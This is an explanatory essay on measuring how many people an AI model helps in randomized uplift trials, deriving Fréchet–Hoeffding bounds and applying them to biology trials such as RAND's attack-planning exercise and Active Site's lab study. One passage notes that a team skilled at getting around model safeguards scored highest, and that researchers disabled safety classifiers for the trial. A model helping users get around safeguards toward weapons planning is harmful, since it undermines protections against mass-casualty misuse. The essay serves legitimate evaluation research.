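# How many people did the model help? Fréchet–Hoeffding and Makarov bounds in AI uplift trials

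## What a two-arm uplift trial observes

An uplift trial is a randomized experiment that measures how access to an AI model changes what people can do. Researchers give all participants the same task, randomly assign them to two arms, and compare the arms at the end. The access arm can use the model, usually along with the internet, while the control arm has only ordinary resources, most often just the internet. People in AI policy commonly call such a trial a "human uplift study". Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) call this name a misnomer in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, because not all of these studies find uplift.

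The comparison yields an average effect, which is the success rate with access minus the success rate without it. The share of people the model helped can be larger than this difference, though readers often treat the two as the same. If 60% of people succeed with the model and 40% without it, the model could have helped 20% of them and harmed no one, or helped 50% and caused another 30% to fail. The trial's results would look the same in both cases. The two success rates do limit the possible answers to a range, whose limits are called Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds when people simply pass or fail. Makarov bounds are used when the task has a score. Both kinds of bounds are needed because a two-arm trial records each person's result either with the model or without it, but not both.

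### Why companies and governments run them

Most AI evaluation tests the model alone on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. This leaves out the user, who may ask poor questions or miss a wrong answer, so benchmark scores can differ greatly from what people achieve with the model. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) compared novices with and without language models on eight sets of biology tasks. The models working alone often outscored the novices who had access to them, so the models' scores would have overstated how well those novices did.

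AI companies use the trials when they decide what safeguards a model needs. In a February 2026 system card (the safety document that accompanies a model), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, listed two biology uplift trials among the evaluations it runs under its Responsible Scaling Policy. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) covered seven AI companies but listed a trial only for Anthropic. Governments are interested too. *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024) reported that researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States were assessing how well OpenAI's GPT-4o could help people with standard laboratory tasks, partly to understand the risks.

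The question such evidence must answer has changed as models have improved. *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment from September 2026, reports that Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to give significant help with chemical or biological weapons to people with basic technical backgrounds. Its decision about Claude Mythos 5.1 therefore depended on whether the model could replace expert researchers or meaningfully speed them up. The reviewers urged the company to scale up its evaluations with human participants.

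The trials available by late 2026 differ mainly in what participants must produce. Some require physical laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week trial of this kind with 153 people. Others require a written plan, which experts grade against a rubric. In the Anthropic trial that the Future of Life Institute described, groups of eight to ten participants had up to two days to draft one. Still others use question sets, like those of Zhang and colleagues, whose novices were 4.16 times as accurate with a model as without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with the people running them ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110.

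### What random assignment secures

Participants are assigned to arms at random, so assignment doesn't depend on their skill, their motivation or how they would do in either arm. The success rate in the access arm is therefore an unbiased estimate of p1, the rate if all participants had had access to the model. Likewise, the control arm's success rate is an unbiased estimate of p0, the rate if none had had access. If people chose for themselves whether to use the model, a gap between users and non-users would be weak evidence that it helped, because more skilled people might choose it more often and would have done better anyway.

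These definitions refer to results that never happened, so statisticians use potential outcomes, the two results one person would get with and without access to the model. Here are both potential outcomes for six imaginary participants.

| Participant | With access | Without access | Effect of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | succeeds | succeeds | none |
| Ben | succeeds | fails | helped |
| Chloe | succeeds | fails | helped |
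| Dev | fails | succeeds | hurt |
| Ema | fails | fails | none |
| Farid | succeeds | fails | helped |

Four of the six would succeed with access and two would succeed without it, so p1 is 4/6, p0 is 2/6 and the average effect is 2/6, or one third. The share helped, meaning the fraction of all participants who would succeed with access and fail without it, is 3/6. The share hurt, meaning the fraction who would fail with access and succeed without it, is 1/6.

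Suppose we run the trial and randomly assign Ana, Ben and Ema to the access arm. We then observe only half of the outcomes in the table.

| Participant | With access | Without access | What the effect could be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | succeeds | ? | none or helped |
| Ben | succeeds | ? | none or helped |
| Chloe | ? | fails | none or helped |
| Dev | ? | succeeds | none or hurt |
| Ema | fails | ? | none or hurt |
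| Farid | ? | fails | none or helped |

The observed success rates match those in the full table: two out of three with access and one out of three without. This took some luck with six people, since only six of the twenty ways to split them into two groups of three reproduce both rates. But the estimated average effect, averaged over all twenty splits, is exactly one third, and a badly misleading split is rare in a large trial.

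The trial data don't show the model's effect on each individual. Ana and Ben now look identical, though the model changed the outcome for only one of them. Recruiting more people doesn't fix this, because each new participant adds another row with one outcome missing.

*Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. In Holland's example, a pupil spends a year on either a new arithmetic program or the standard one. A test at the end shows the pupil's score after that program, but the score after the other can never be observed. Holland allows for having each person do the task both ways, but only on the assumptions that the timing makes no difference and that the first attempt doesn't affect the second. The second assumption looks doubtful for someone learning a skill.

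### Four types of participant

When each participant either passes or fails, their two potential outcomes can combine in four ways. Some participants pass with or without access to the model, and some fail either way. Helped participants pass only with access, and hurt participants pass only without it.

Access to the model can hurt some participants even though they are free to ignore it, because they don't know in advance when they should. A confident wrong answer can lead someone to try an approach that a web search would not have suggested, and checking the model's answers takes time. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the models often gave participants wrong specifics on one of the tasks.

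The two success rates are sums over these types. People who succeed with access either would have succeeded anyway or owe it to the model. People who succeed without access either would have succeeded with it too or would have been worse off with it. So:

p1 = share who succeed either way + share helped

p0 = share who succeed either way + share hurt

Subtracting the second line from the first removes the people who succeed either way:

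p1 − p0 = share helped − share hurt

This identity holds in any population. In the six-person table, it is 4/6 − 2/6 = 3/6 − 1/6. The average effect is thus a net figure, like the change in a town's population without separate counts of arrivals and departures. A trial can estimate the average effect very precisely without determining what share of people the model helped or what share it harmed.

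Take two populations of 100 people each.

| Type | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds either way | 40 | 10 |
| Helped | 20 | 50 |
| Hurt | 0 | 30 |
| Fails either way | 40 | 10 |
| Succeed with access (p1) | 60% | 60% |
| Succeed without access (p0) | 40% | 40% |

In population A, the model helps 20 people succeed who would otherwise have failed, and it harms no one. In population B, it changes the result for 80 people out of 100, helping some and harming others. Apart from chance variation, an uplift trial would produce the same results in both populations, however many people took part.

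The four shares must add up to 100%, and the trial supplies p1 and p0. That makes three equations for four unknowns, so one number is still free. For example, if one person in population A moves into "helped" and another into "hurt", with one taken from each of the other two types, both success rates stay the same. *Sensitivity analysis for the probability of benefit in randomized controlled trials* (Ciocănea-Teodorescu, Gabriel and Sjölander, 2025) gives the relations in general form, and these imply that any one of the four shares, together with p1 and p0, determines the other three.

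A two-arm trial can estimate the average effect but not the share of people helped. The average of the individual differences equals the difference between the two column averages in the potential-outcomes table, as Hernán and Robins note in their textbook *Causal Inference* (2024). Estimating the average effect therefore requires only the distribution of values in each column, called a marginal distribution, and each arm of the trial supplies one column. The share helped depends on how many people have a particular pair of entries. Finding it requires the joint distribution, which describes how the columns line up person by person, and a two-arm trial does not reveal this.

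The textbook has its own table with an average effect of zero, for heart transplants in twenty members of Zeus's family. Ten would die with the transplant and ten without it, yet the operation would save six of the twenty and kill six others. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus 2022) gives a similar example about websites. If half of users click on the old version of a page and half on the new one, the change may have affected nobody, or it may have made half of the users start clicking and the other half stop.

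None of this is controversial among statisticians, but non-specialists often miss it. Even a randomized trial cannot determine the probability of benefit without strong, untestable assumptions, a point that *Sharp symbolic nonparametric bounds for measures of benefit* (2023) calls "commonly misunderstood".

### Access, use, and teams

Random assignment determines who may use the model, but not who uses it, how much, or how well. Someone in the access arm who tries the model for an hour and goes back to searching the web still has a "with access" outcome, which counts towards p1. A dropout's outcome also counts if the researchers keep dropouts in the arm they started in, as Hong and colleagues did. Participants in both arms of their trial named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Strictly, then, the share helped is the share of people who would succeed with access to the model but fail without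 it (it can also be defined in other ways, for example as a fraction of those who succeeded).

The potential-outcomes table assumes that each person's result depends only on their own arm, so it stops making sense if participants swap tips across arms or if people in the control arm secretly use a chatbot. One expert who spoke to Paskov and colleagues expected more cheating by control participants than in a drug trial, where control patients probably have no way of getting the drug.

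In some uplift trials each participant is a team. Holland's framework allows this, since its units can be people, households or plots of land. The best-known example is a red-team exercise, in which people play the attacker, from the research organization RAND. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, tested two language models from summer 2023. Twelve teams of three researchers had seven weeks, and at most 80 hours of work per member, to plan an attack in one of four fictional scenarios. In every scenario one team had only the internet, and two teams each had the internet and one of the models. Experts in biology and security rated the viability of each plan on a nine-point scale.

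The teams with a model averaged 3.30 and the teams without one 3.52. The gap of 0.22 points had a p-value of 0.64, meaning that if access made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 64% of the time. The researchers concluded that planning of this kind was beyond what the models could help with. They tested models from 2023, so the result provides little evidence about those of 2026.

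RAND randomized teams, so the trial has 12 units rather than 36, and any share helped would be a share of teams, which would not convert into a share of people. The suggested team was a strategist, someone with biology experience and someone who knew language models. A model that adds nothing to such a group might still greatly help one of its members working alone.

The scores by scenario also show how easily a difference between teams can be mistaken for a model's effect on one team. In three scenarios, the teams with a model did worse on average than the team without one. In the fourth, they did better by 0.81 points. Every comparison was between different teams, so these scores don't establish that the model helped in one scenario out of four. Mouton and colleagues suspected that the internet-only team in the fourth scenario, which had spent the first page of its plan disputing the premise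 of the exercise, was simply weak.

RAND added three more teams, all with access to a model. Two knew little about biology or language models, and their plans ranked last and third from last among all 15. The researchers could not tell how much worse, if at all, those two teams would have done without a model, because no comparable team worked without one. The third team was skilled at getting around the models' safeguards, and it received the highest score of all, though from fewer experts and outside the formal scoring process. Based on its chat logs and conversations with its members, the researchers attributed its strong biology score mostly to careful reading of published papers.

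## What it means to say that the model helped someone

The share helped is a fraction of everyone in the trial. But "the fraction whose success the model caused" could equally mean a fraction of the people who succeeded, or of the people who would otherwise have failed. All three fractions count the same people, but each divides by a different group, and they can differ by a factor of twenty.

### Three shares and their names

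Take everyone who succeeds with the model. The fraction of them who would have failed without it is the share of successes due to access. Now take everyone who would fail without the model. The fraction of them who would succeed with it is the share of failures averted. Both come from the share helped by division, since a fraction p1 of all participants succeed with access and a fraction 1 − p0 fail without it:

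share of successes due to access = share helped ÷ p1

share of failures averted = share helped ÷ (1 − p0)

Suppose the same 1,000 people attempt two tasks, one hard and one easy.

| | Hard task | Easy task |
|---|---|---|
| Succeed either way | 10 | 850 |
| Helped | 40 | 90 |
| Hurt | 10 | 10 |
| Fail either way | 940 | 50 |
| Succeed with access (p1) | 5% | 94% |
| Succeed without access (p0) | 2% | 86% |
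| Average effect | 3 points | 8 points |
| Share helped | 4% | 9% |
| Share of successes due to access | 80% | 9.6% |
| Share of failures averted | 4.1% | 64% |

On the hard task, the model helps 4% of the people, and 80% of the successes with access are due to it. Readers would probably think the model mattered little if they saw only the first figure, and a great deal if they saw only the second. On the easy task, the model accounts for fewer than one success in ten, because most people need no help, but it helps 90 of the 140 people who would have failed without it.

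Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, call the share helped the "probability of necessity and sufficiency". Their "probability of necessity" is the chance that someone who had both the exposure and the outcome would not have had the outcome without the exposure. A court needs this number when it asks whether a drug killed a patient who took it. Their "probability of sufficiency" is the chance that exposure would have produced the outcome in someone who had neither. In a randomized trial, the probability of necessity equals the share of successes due to access, and the probability of sufficiency equals the share of failures averted.

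The equalities can fail when people choose their own exposure. Tian and Pearl give the example of an invented lawsuit over a drug. In a trial, 16 per 1,000 patients die with the drug and 14 per 1,000 without it, so the drug seems to cause an eighth of the deaths among those who take it. Among patients who decide for themselves, 2 per 1,000 users and 28 per 1,000 non-users die. Tian and Pearl deduce from the two sets of data together that the terminally ill all avoided the drug, and that it caused every death among people who chose to take it. Similarly, the share of successes due to model access among an uplift trial's recruits may differ from the share among people who seek out a model on their own.

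Economists independently developed the share of failures averted while studying whether slanted news and advertising change what people do. They call it the persuasion rate. Jun and Lee (2018), in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, define it as the fraction of people who take an action after exposure to a message, among those who would not otherwise take it. This excludes "preaching to the converted", such as showing a partisan news channel to someone who already votes for that party. Jun and Lee (2024), in *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences*, add a "backward" persuasion rate, which is the same as the probability of necessity.

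Knowing more than the average effect is useful in practice. A message may change few minds because few people were open to persuasion, or because it failed with most of those who were. Better targeting might fix the first problem, while the second calls for a better message. Similarly, the average effect of 8 points on the easy task is less modest than it sounds, because only 14% of people had anything to gain.

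Researchers often estimate both of the narrower shares by substituting the average effect for the share helped. This is exact if access hurts no one. Otherwise the estimate is too low, because each person hurt cancels one person helped in the average. On the hard task, this method would put the share of successes due to access at 60% rather than 80%, and on the easy task it would put the share of failures averted at 57% rather than 64%. Tian and Pearl complain that epidemiologists call the first of these ratios the "attributable fraction" without stating the assumptions that would justify the name.

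The share helped is easy to confuse with the probability that a randomly chosen person from the access arm succeeds and a randomly chosen person from the control arm fails. That probability is p1 × (1 − p0), which a trial can easily estimate. On the easy task it is 13%, while the share helped is 9%. Ruiz and Madrid Padilla (2022) stress in *High Confidence Inference on the Probability an Individual Benefits from Treatment* that the two generally differ. The random draw compares two different people, while the share helped compares each person with themselves, and people who do well with the model would often have done well anyway.

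### Deadlines, unused access and luck

All these definitions assume that a participant has one definite result with access and one without. For some participants, those results are hard to specify.

Someone who would finish the task on day 50 with the model and on day 60 without it counts as helped in an eight-week trial, which ends on day 56. The result is the same for someone who would finish by day 56 with the model but never without it. A ten-week trial would count the first person as succeeding either way, and a six-week trial as failing either way. The share helped can therefore rise or fall as the deadline moves, even if the model and the people stay the same, because "would have failed without access" means "would have failed by the deadline". If a ten-day delay makes no difference to the risk under study, a pass-or-fail result at a fixed date will overstate the help that matters.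 Researchers can record completion times instead, which turns the outcome into a score.

A participant who has access but never opens the model would normally have the same result in either arm, so they count as unaffected. They still belong in the denominator, so the share of participants helped by access can be smaller than the share of users helped. If 30 of 100 participants never open the model and it helps 14 of the other 70, access helped 14% of participants and 20% of users.

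A trial cannot estimate the 20% by simply dropping the non-users. The control arm also contains people who would have ignored the model, and nobody knows which ones they are, so the trial would no longer be comparing similar groups. We also can't infer from the 20% what would happen if everyone used the model, since the people who ignored it may have needed it least or been least able to use it well. Jun and Lee face the same problem with free newspaper subscriptions. If nobody who gets a subscription reads the paper, researchers can learn almost nothing from the experiment about how persuasive the paper is.

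The hardest case is when success depends partly on luck. A cell culture can fail for reasons the person tending it could not have foreseen, and someone searching the web may miss the right page by chance. The earlier table of six participants lists Ben as succeeding with access and failing without it. But he might succeed seven times in ten with access and five times in ten without it, in which case neither entry describes him well.

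Tian and Pearl treat this sort of probability as ignorance about fixed facts. In their view, background conditions determine what Ben would do in either arm, but we don't know what those conditions are. They concede that using such probabilities to predict the effect of a change requires the conditions to stay constant over time. They find this reasonable for machines and for patients' genetic traits, but less so for economic life, where circumstances fluctuate. A novice learning laboratory work over several weeks seems closer to the economic case.

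### Whether anyone can check the claim

The statistician Philip Dawid raised a more basic objection in *Causal inference without counterfactuals* (2000). One of each person's two results is always missing, so nobody can test researchers' assumptions about the missing result, even though their conclusions may depend on those assumptions.

Dawid and Senn (2023) applied this to medicine in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*. Pearl and a colleague had proposed that doctors weigh a treatment's probability of benefit against its probability of harm, which correspond to the share helped and the share hurt. Dawid and Senn called this approach "dangerously misguided". They argued that it makes sense to treat a patient's results with and without the treatment as both real only if the present state of the universe determines everything that follows, and that even then no doctor has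 the information to make use of this.

Dawid and Senn's practical argument uses a treatment with which 49% of patients recover, against 21% without it. Treating everyone yields the most recoveries. But if the probability of benefit is 49% and the probability of harm is 21%, a cautious doctor who counts each harm as heavily as three benefits would withhold the treatment, and only 21% of patients would recover. Dawid and Senn find it hard to see how this could be ethical.

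Stephen Senn has argued that medicine overestimates how much patients differ in their response to drugs. In *Don't take it personally*, a 2018 seminar, Senn claimed that we know much less about true variation in drugs' effects than we think. Slides from Senn (2019) give an example with two ulcer drugs, esomeprazole, which healed 92.1% of patients, and pantoprazole, which healed 87.3%. These results fit equally well whether none or all of the patients who did not heal on esomeprazole would have healed on pantoprazole. In the first case, 4.8% of patients needed esomeprazole rather than pantoprazole to heal, and in the second, 12.7% did.

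Even these stories assume that each patient reliably responds to a drug or reliably doesn't, and one trial can't establish that either. If 60% of an access arm succeeds, 60% of people may always succeed with the model, or everyone may have a 60% chance. If the researchers could erase everyone's memory and run the trial again, the same people would succeed in the first case, but about 40% of them would fail in the second.

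The labels "responder" and "non-responder" make it easy to mistake differences in outcome for differences in treatment effect. *Individual response to antidepressants for depression in adults* illustrates this with a simulated trial of 30 patients. Someone who looks only at the treated group sees some patients improve more than others and may sort them into these two categories, even though the untreated group varies too. The equivalent mistake in an uplift trial is to say the model helped everyone who succeeded in the access arm.

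Distinguishing people who respond consistently to a treatment from those who improved by chance requires treating the same person more than once. *The Precision HYpertenSIon Care (PHYSIC) study* gives each patient four blood-pressure drugs and then repeats two of them. Dawid and Senn cite a study that gave each volunteer two versions of a drug, each on two occasions. It found no evidence that the difference between the versions varied from one volunteer to another, and the average difference across all volunteers was a better guide to the difference for any one volunteer than that person's own measurements.

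Dawid's point about untestable assumptions is decisive against reporting a single number for the share helped from a two-arm trial alone. It has much less force against reporting a range, because a range needs no assumption about how a person's two results are related. Dawid and Senn calculate such a range themselves, in an example where the probability of benefit must lie between 28% and 49%.

Their argument about recoveries is correct if only the number of people who succeed matters, because the average effect is then enough to make the decision. Whether anything else should matter is a question about values. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) shows that a decision-maker can care about unrealized results without being inconsistent, and argues that statisticians should not prescribe people's preferences.

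Some questions are about the cause of something that has already happened, rather than which treatment to choose. One example is how many of the access arm's successes were due to the model. One can decline to ask this, but the average effect doesn't answer it. According to *The Probability of Causation* (2017), there is currently no way to study such questions without potential outcomes.

### If each person has a chance of success

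The remaining worry is determinism, the assumption that every outcome is fixed in advance. Beckers (2025), in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, agrees with Dawid that we shouldn't assume this, and with Pearl that claims about what would have happened can still have a definite meaning.

Each person has a probability b of success with access to the model and c without it. If b and c reflect everything about the person and their situation that affects the result, only chance is left, and Beckers treats the results with and without access as independent, like two separate coin tosses. Dawid suggested the same assumption in 2000, as did two of his critics in their reply. The probability that a person would succeed with access and fail without it is then b × (1 − c), and the share helped is the average of this over everyone, as Watson and Beckers set out in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic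 Causal Models* (2026). The share hurt is the average of c × (1 − b).

Ben's chance of success is 70% with access and 50% without it, so his probability of being helped is 0.7 × 0.5, or 35%, and his probability of being hurt is 0.5 × 0.3, or 15%. The difference, 20 points, is how much access raises his chance of success.

The share of people the model helped now depends on how much of the outcome is luck. In each of these populations, 60% succeed with access to the model and 40% succeed without it.

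| Chances of success | Share helped | Share hurt |
|---|---|---|
| No luck: 40% of people always succeed, 20% succeed only with access, 40% never succeed | 20% | 0% |
| Half the people have a 90% chance with access and 70% without; the other half have 30% and 10% | 27% | 7% |
| Everyone has a 60% chance with access and 40% without | 36% | 16% |

Some people count as hurt in two of the three cases, even though access lowers nobody's chances in any of them. Watson and Beckers accept that their account implies this. When everyone has the same chances, the share helped is p1 × (1 − p0), the same as for two people drawn at random, because a stranger's result is then as informative as one's own.

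This makes monotonicity (the assumption that access makes no one fail who would otherwise have succeeded) much more demanding. It now requires that each person be either certain to succeed with the model or certain to fail without it, not just that access never lower anyone's chances.

The account also gives an odd result for a model that does nothing. If everyone has a 50% chance of success in both arms, the formula counts 25% of participants as helped and 25% as hurt. Even a participant who never opened the model would have a 25% chance of having been "helped". Most people would say that such a participant would have had the same luck in either arm, and on that assumption the share helped is zero. No trial can show which assumption about luck is right, so the compromise only partly answers Dawid's complaint.

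Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*, show why the source of the variation matters. A player must fire either a six-chamber or a seven-chamber gun, each loaded with one bullet. Switching to the seven-chamber gun lowers the risk of death from 1/6 to 1/7. But if the two spins are independent, the switch "saves" the player in 6 of 42 cases and "kills" them in 5. A rule that gives deaths caused twice the weight of lives saved would therefore lead to the absurd recommendation that the player use the more dangerous gun.

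A similar case has two snakebite antidotes instead of guns. One fails in the sixth of patients who have a certain genetic condition, and the other fails in the seventh who have an unrelated one. Switching saves and kills the same fractions as before, but those fractions now describe particular people. A doctor who hesitates to switch at least has an understandable reason, since some patients who would have lived will die.

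Gelman and Mikhaeil conclude that one has to decide what counts as harm before choosing how to model the outcomes. For roulette, they would average over the luck first and then compare each person's chances. The same choice arises with help from an AI model. A participant who cannot follow a published method until the model explains it resembles a snakebite patient, because something about them makes access necessary. A participant whose culture happens to survive is more like the roulette player, and it is clearer to say that access raised their chances by some amount than that it did or didn't help them. Most laboratory tasks probably involve both kinds of help, and a trial in which each person makes one attempt cannot measure the mix.

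The two success rates confine the share helped to the same range whether each person's results are fixed in advance or depend partly on chance. This is because, as Watson and Beckers prove, models with chance and models without it allow exactly the same joint distributions of the two results when no further assumptions are made.

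## Bounds for pass-or-fail outcomes

Given a trial's two success rates, the share helped determines the shares of the other three types of participant. Because no share can be negative, the share helped can rise or fall only until one of the four shares reaches zero.

### Deriving the limits

Let t be the share of participants who would succeed either way. Subtraction then gives the shares of the other three types. Zhang and Richardson (2025), in *Individual Treatment Effect*, arrange all four in a two-by-two table like this one.

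| | Succeeds without access | Fails without access | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds with access | t | p1 − t (helped) | p1 |
| Fails with access | p0 − t (hurt) | 1 − p1 − p0 + t | 1 − p1 |
| Total | p0 | 1 − p0 | 1 |

An uplift trial estimates the totals in the margins, which is where the term "marginal distribution" comes from. All we know about the four inner cells is that they add up to those totals and that none is negative. Each cell therefore puts one limit on t:

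- The share who succeed either way can't be negative, so t is at least 0.
- The share helped can't be negative, so t is at most p1.
- The share hurt can't be negative, so t is at most p0.
- The share who fail either way can't be negative, so t is at least p1 + p0 − 1.

The share helped is p1 − t, so it is smallest when t is largest, and the reverse. Substituting the two extreme values of t gives the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds:

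larger of 0 and p1 − p0 ≤ share helped ≤ smaller of p1 and 1 − p0

The same steps give the limits on the share hurt:

larger of 0 and p0 − p1 ≤ share hurt ≤ smaller of p0 and 1 − p1

Everyone the model helps would succeed with access and fail without it, so the share helped can't exceed the success rate with access or the failure rate without it. If access raises the success rate by 20 points, the model must have helped at least 20% of people, even if it caused others to fail.

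If the success rate is 60% with access and 40% without, t can be anything from 0% to 40%, so the share helped is between 20% and 60% and the share hurt is between 0% and 40%. In Population B earlier, the model helped 50 people in 100 and hurt 30, which is less extreme than the upper limits of 60 helped and 40 hurt.

The underlying inequality is implicit in George Boole's 1854 work on logic, and Maurice Fréchet derived it explicitly in 1935. Zhang and Richardson note that the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds are strictly a version for numerical outcomes, but the two versions give the same limits when people can only pass or fail. In *Making The Most Out Of Programme Evaluations and Social Experiments*, Heckman, Smith and Clements (1997) made an early application of such inequalities to experiments on social programmes and found them not very informative. How informative they are depends heavily on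 the success rates.

### Why the two rates allow nothing tighter

To show that these limits are sharp, meaning no looser than necessary, we need a population for each limit that reaches it and would produce exactly the observed success rates.

In a hypothetical group of 100 people, numbered 1 to 100, people 1 to 60 would succeed with access. Forty people would succeed without it, but the trial doesn't show which forty. If they are people 1 to 40, access helps people 41 to 60 and hurts nobody, so the share helped is 20%. If they are people 61 to 100, access helps the first 60 people and hurts the other 40, so the share helped is 60%.

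Every value in between is possible too. If the forty are people 21 to 60, then again 20 people are helped. Each time this block of forty moves up by one person, one more person is helped and one more is hurt, until the block reaches people 61 to 100.

This works for any pair of success rates. If 80% of people would succeed with access and 50% would succeed without it, the two groups must overlap, because the percentages add up to more than 100. At least 30% would succeed either way, so the model could have helped at most 50%, which is 1 − p0.

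So no cleverer analysis of the two success rates can narrow the range. That takes further data or further assumptions.

Wu, Ding and colleagues (2024) object in *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* that the true value equals the lower or upper limit only in extreme populations. The lower limit is the true value only if access helps nobody or hurts nobody. The upper limit is the true value only if nobody would succeed either way or nobody would fail either way.

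If the success rates are 60% with the model and 40% without it, the share helped reaches its upper limit only if everyone who could do the task alone would fail with the model and everyone else would succeed with it. On most tasks, people who do well without the model would also tend to do well with it, so the true share helped is probably well below that limit. The lower limit is more plausible because it requires only that access hurts nobody. These are judgments about the task and the people doing it, and they need evidence beyond the two success rates. The range shows which values are possible without implying that they are equally likely.

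### How wide the range is

Suppose access raises the success rate. The share helped is at least p1 − p0, and at most either p1 or 1 − p0, whichever is smaller. Subtracting the lower limit from p1 leaves p0, and subtracting it from 1 − p0 leaves 1 − p1, so the width of the range is the smaller of p0 and 1 − p1. If access doesn't raise the success rate, the lower limit is 0 and the width is the smaller of p1 and 1 − p0. One formula covers both cases:

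width = smallest of p0, 1 − p0, p1 and 1 − p1

The range for the share hurt has the same width, because the two shares always differ by exactly the average effect.

The width is also the largest share of people whom access could have hurt if it raised the success rate, or helped if it lowered the rate. Kallus derives the same expression for the largest share of people who could be worse off under whichever option works better on average.

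| With access (p1) | Without access (p0) | Share helped | Share hurt | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0% to 50% | 0% to 50% | 50 points |
| 60% | 40% | 20% to 60% | 0% to 40% | 40 points |
| 95% | 60% | 35% to 40% | 0% to 5% | 5 points |
| 25% | 5% | 20% to 25% | 0% to 5% | 5 points |
| 10% | 0% | 10% | 0% | none |

The range is widest when half of each arm succeeds, and it narrows as either success rate approaches 0% or 100%, so a report should give both success rates, not just their difference. If 60% of people succeed with access and 40% without it, the average effect is 20 points and access helped between 20% and 60% of people. With rates of 25% and 5%, the average effect is the same, but access helped between 20% and 25%.

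In the last row, nobody succeeds without access, so access can't hurt anyone, and everyone who succeeds with it was helped by it. Kallus proves that the share hurt can be determined exactly only in cases like this, where everyone in one arm has the same result. The share helped then follows from the average effect. A very hard task might come close, but a few dozen failures in a control arm don't establish that the true success rate is zero.

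A larger trial gives more precise estimates of the two limits but doesn't bring them closer together. Zhang and Richardson consider predictions about a single participant based on a very large trial. If both success rates are between 5% and 95%, no prediction that is right at least 95% of the time can rule out any of the three possibilities: that access helped the person, hurt them or made no difference.

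### Limits on the other two shares

Dividing by p1 turns the limits on the share helped into sharp limits on the share of successes due to access, and dividing by 1 − p0 turns them into sharp limits on the share of failures averted. Tian and Pearl obtain all three ranges by linear programming, which finds the smallest and largest values a quantity can take under a set of constraints.

| | Lower limit | Upper limit |
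|---|---|---|
| Share helped | larger of 0 and p1 − p0 | smaller of p1 and 1 − p0 |
| Share of successes due to access | larger of 0 and 1 − p0/p1 | smaller of 1 and (1 − p0)/p1 |
| Share of failures averted | larger of 0 and (p1 − p0)/(1 − p0) | smaller of 1 and p1/(1 − p0) |

The lower limit on the share of successes due to access depends only on the ratio of the success rates with and without access. If access doubles the success rate, at least half of the successes with access are due to it. Tian and Pearl mention that courts have often used a similar rule, holding a defendant responsible if an exposure more than doubled the risk of the harm. They call the rule conservative because the exposure may have caused more than half of the cases even if it less than doubled the risk.

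The upper limits are less helpful because at least one of the last two is 100% whatever the trial finds. If p1 is at most 1 − p0, every success with access could be due to the model, and if p1 is at least 1 − p0, the model could have rescued everyone who would otherwise have failed.

### The Active Site trial

Hong and colleagues' eight-week laboratory trial, reported in February 2026, is a good test of these formulas because some of its tasks were easy for the participants and others were very hard. Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. When it was published, it was the largest and longest randomized trial of whether language models help novices with complex biology in a physical laboratory.

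The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main laboratory methods involved, and 81% were undergraduates. Everyone first received four hours of general training in using language models. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 people to the access arm and 76 to the control arm. Each arm had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Participants had a goal for each task but no instructions on how to reach it, and they could try each task as often as they liked.

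Participants in the access arm could use the internet and the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. They could also use OpenAI's GPT-5 from August. The researchers arranged for the models' safety classifiers, which screen for dangerous content, to be switched off. All of these models are far behind the best ones of late 2026, so the results are best read as a record of what mid-2025 models did for novices.

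The control arm had only the internet. The researchers blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries in search engines, and let participants read online forums but not post on them. Four people in the control arm later reported occasionally using AI tools, but excluding them did not change the conclusions. The staff who judged the results didn't know which arm a sample came from. Twenty-five people left early or missed too many sessions, and the figures below include them.

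The trial had five tasks. The preregistered primary outcome was success at all three "core" tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production (with a harmless virus). The other two tasks were a pipetting exercise and RNA quantification.

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives rounded success rates for every task. The table below lists those rates to one more decimal place, calculated from the differences and ratios in the full paper, along with the resulting bounds on the shares of participants helped and hurt.

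| Task | With access | Without access | Share helped | Share hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 81.8% | 77.6% | 4.2% to 22.4% | 0% to 18.2% |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 13.6% to 44.7% | 0% to 31.2% |
| Molecular cloning | 15.6% | 18.4% | 0% to 15.6% | 2.8% to 18.4% |
| Virus production | 18.2% | 11.8% | 6.3% to 18.2% | 0% to 11.8% |
| RNA quantification | 10.4% | 6.6% | 3.8% to 10.4% | 0% to 6.6% |
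| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0% to 5.2% | 1.4% to 6.6% |

These limits are point estimates that treat the observed success rates as exact, although none of the differences between the arms was statistically significant. The lower limits are especially fragile. For example, the 1.4% minimum for the share hurt on the core tasks comes from a difference of one success between the arms.

The tasks also weren't independent, because participants could attempt virus production only after succeeding at cell culture. Someone may therefore count as helped with virus production because the model got them through cell culture, even if it didn't help them after that.

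### Cell culture: a wide range

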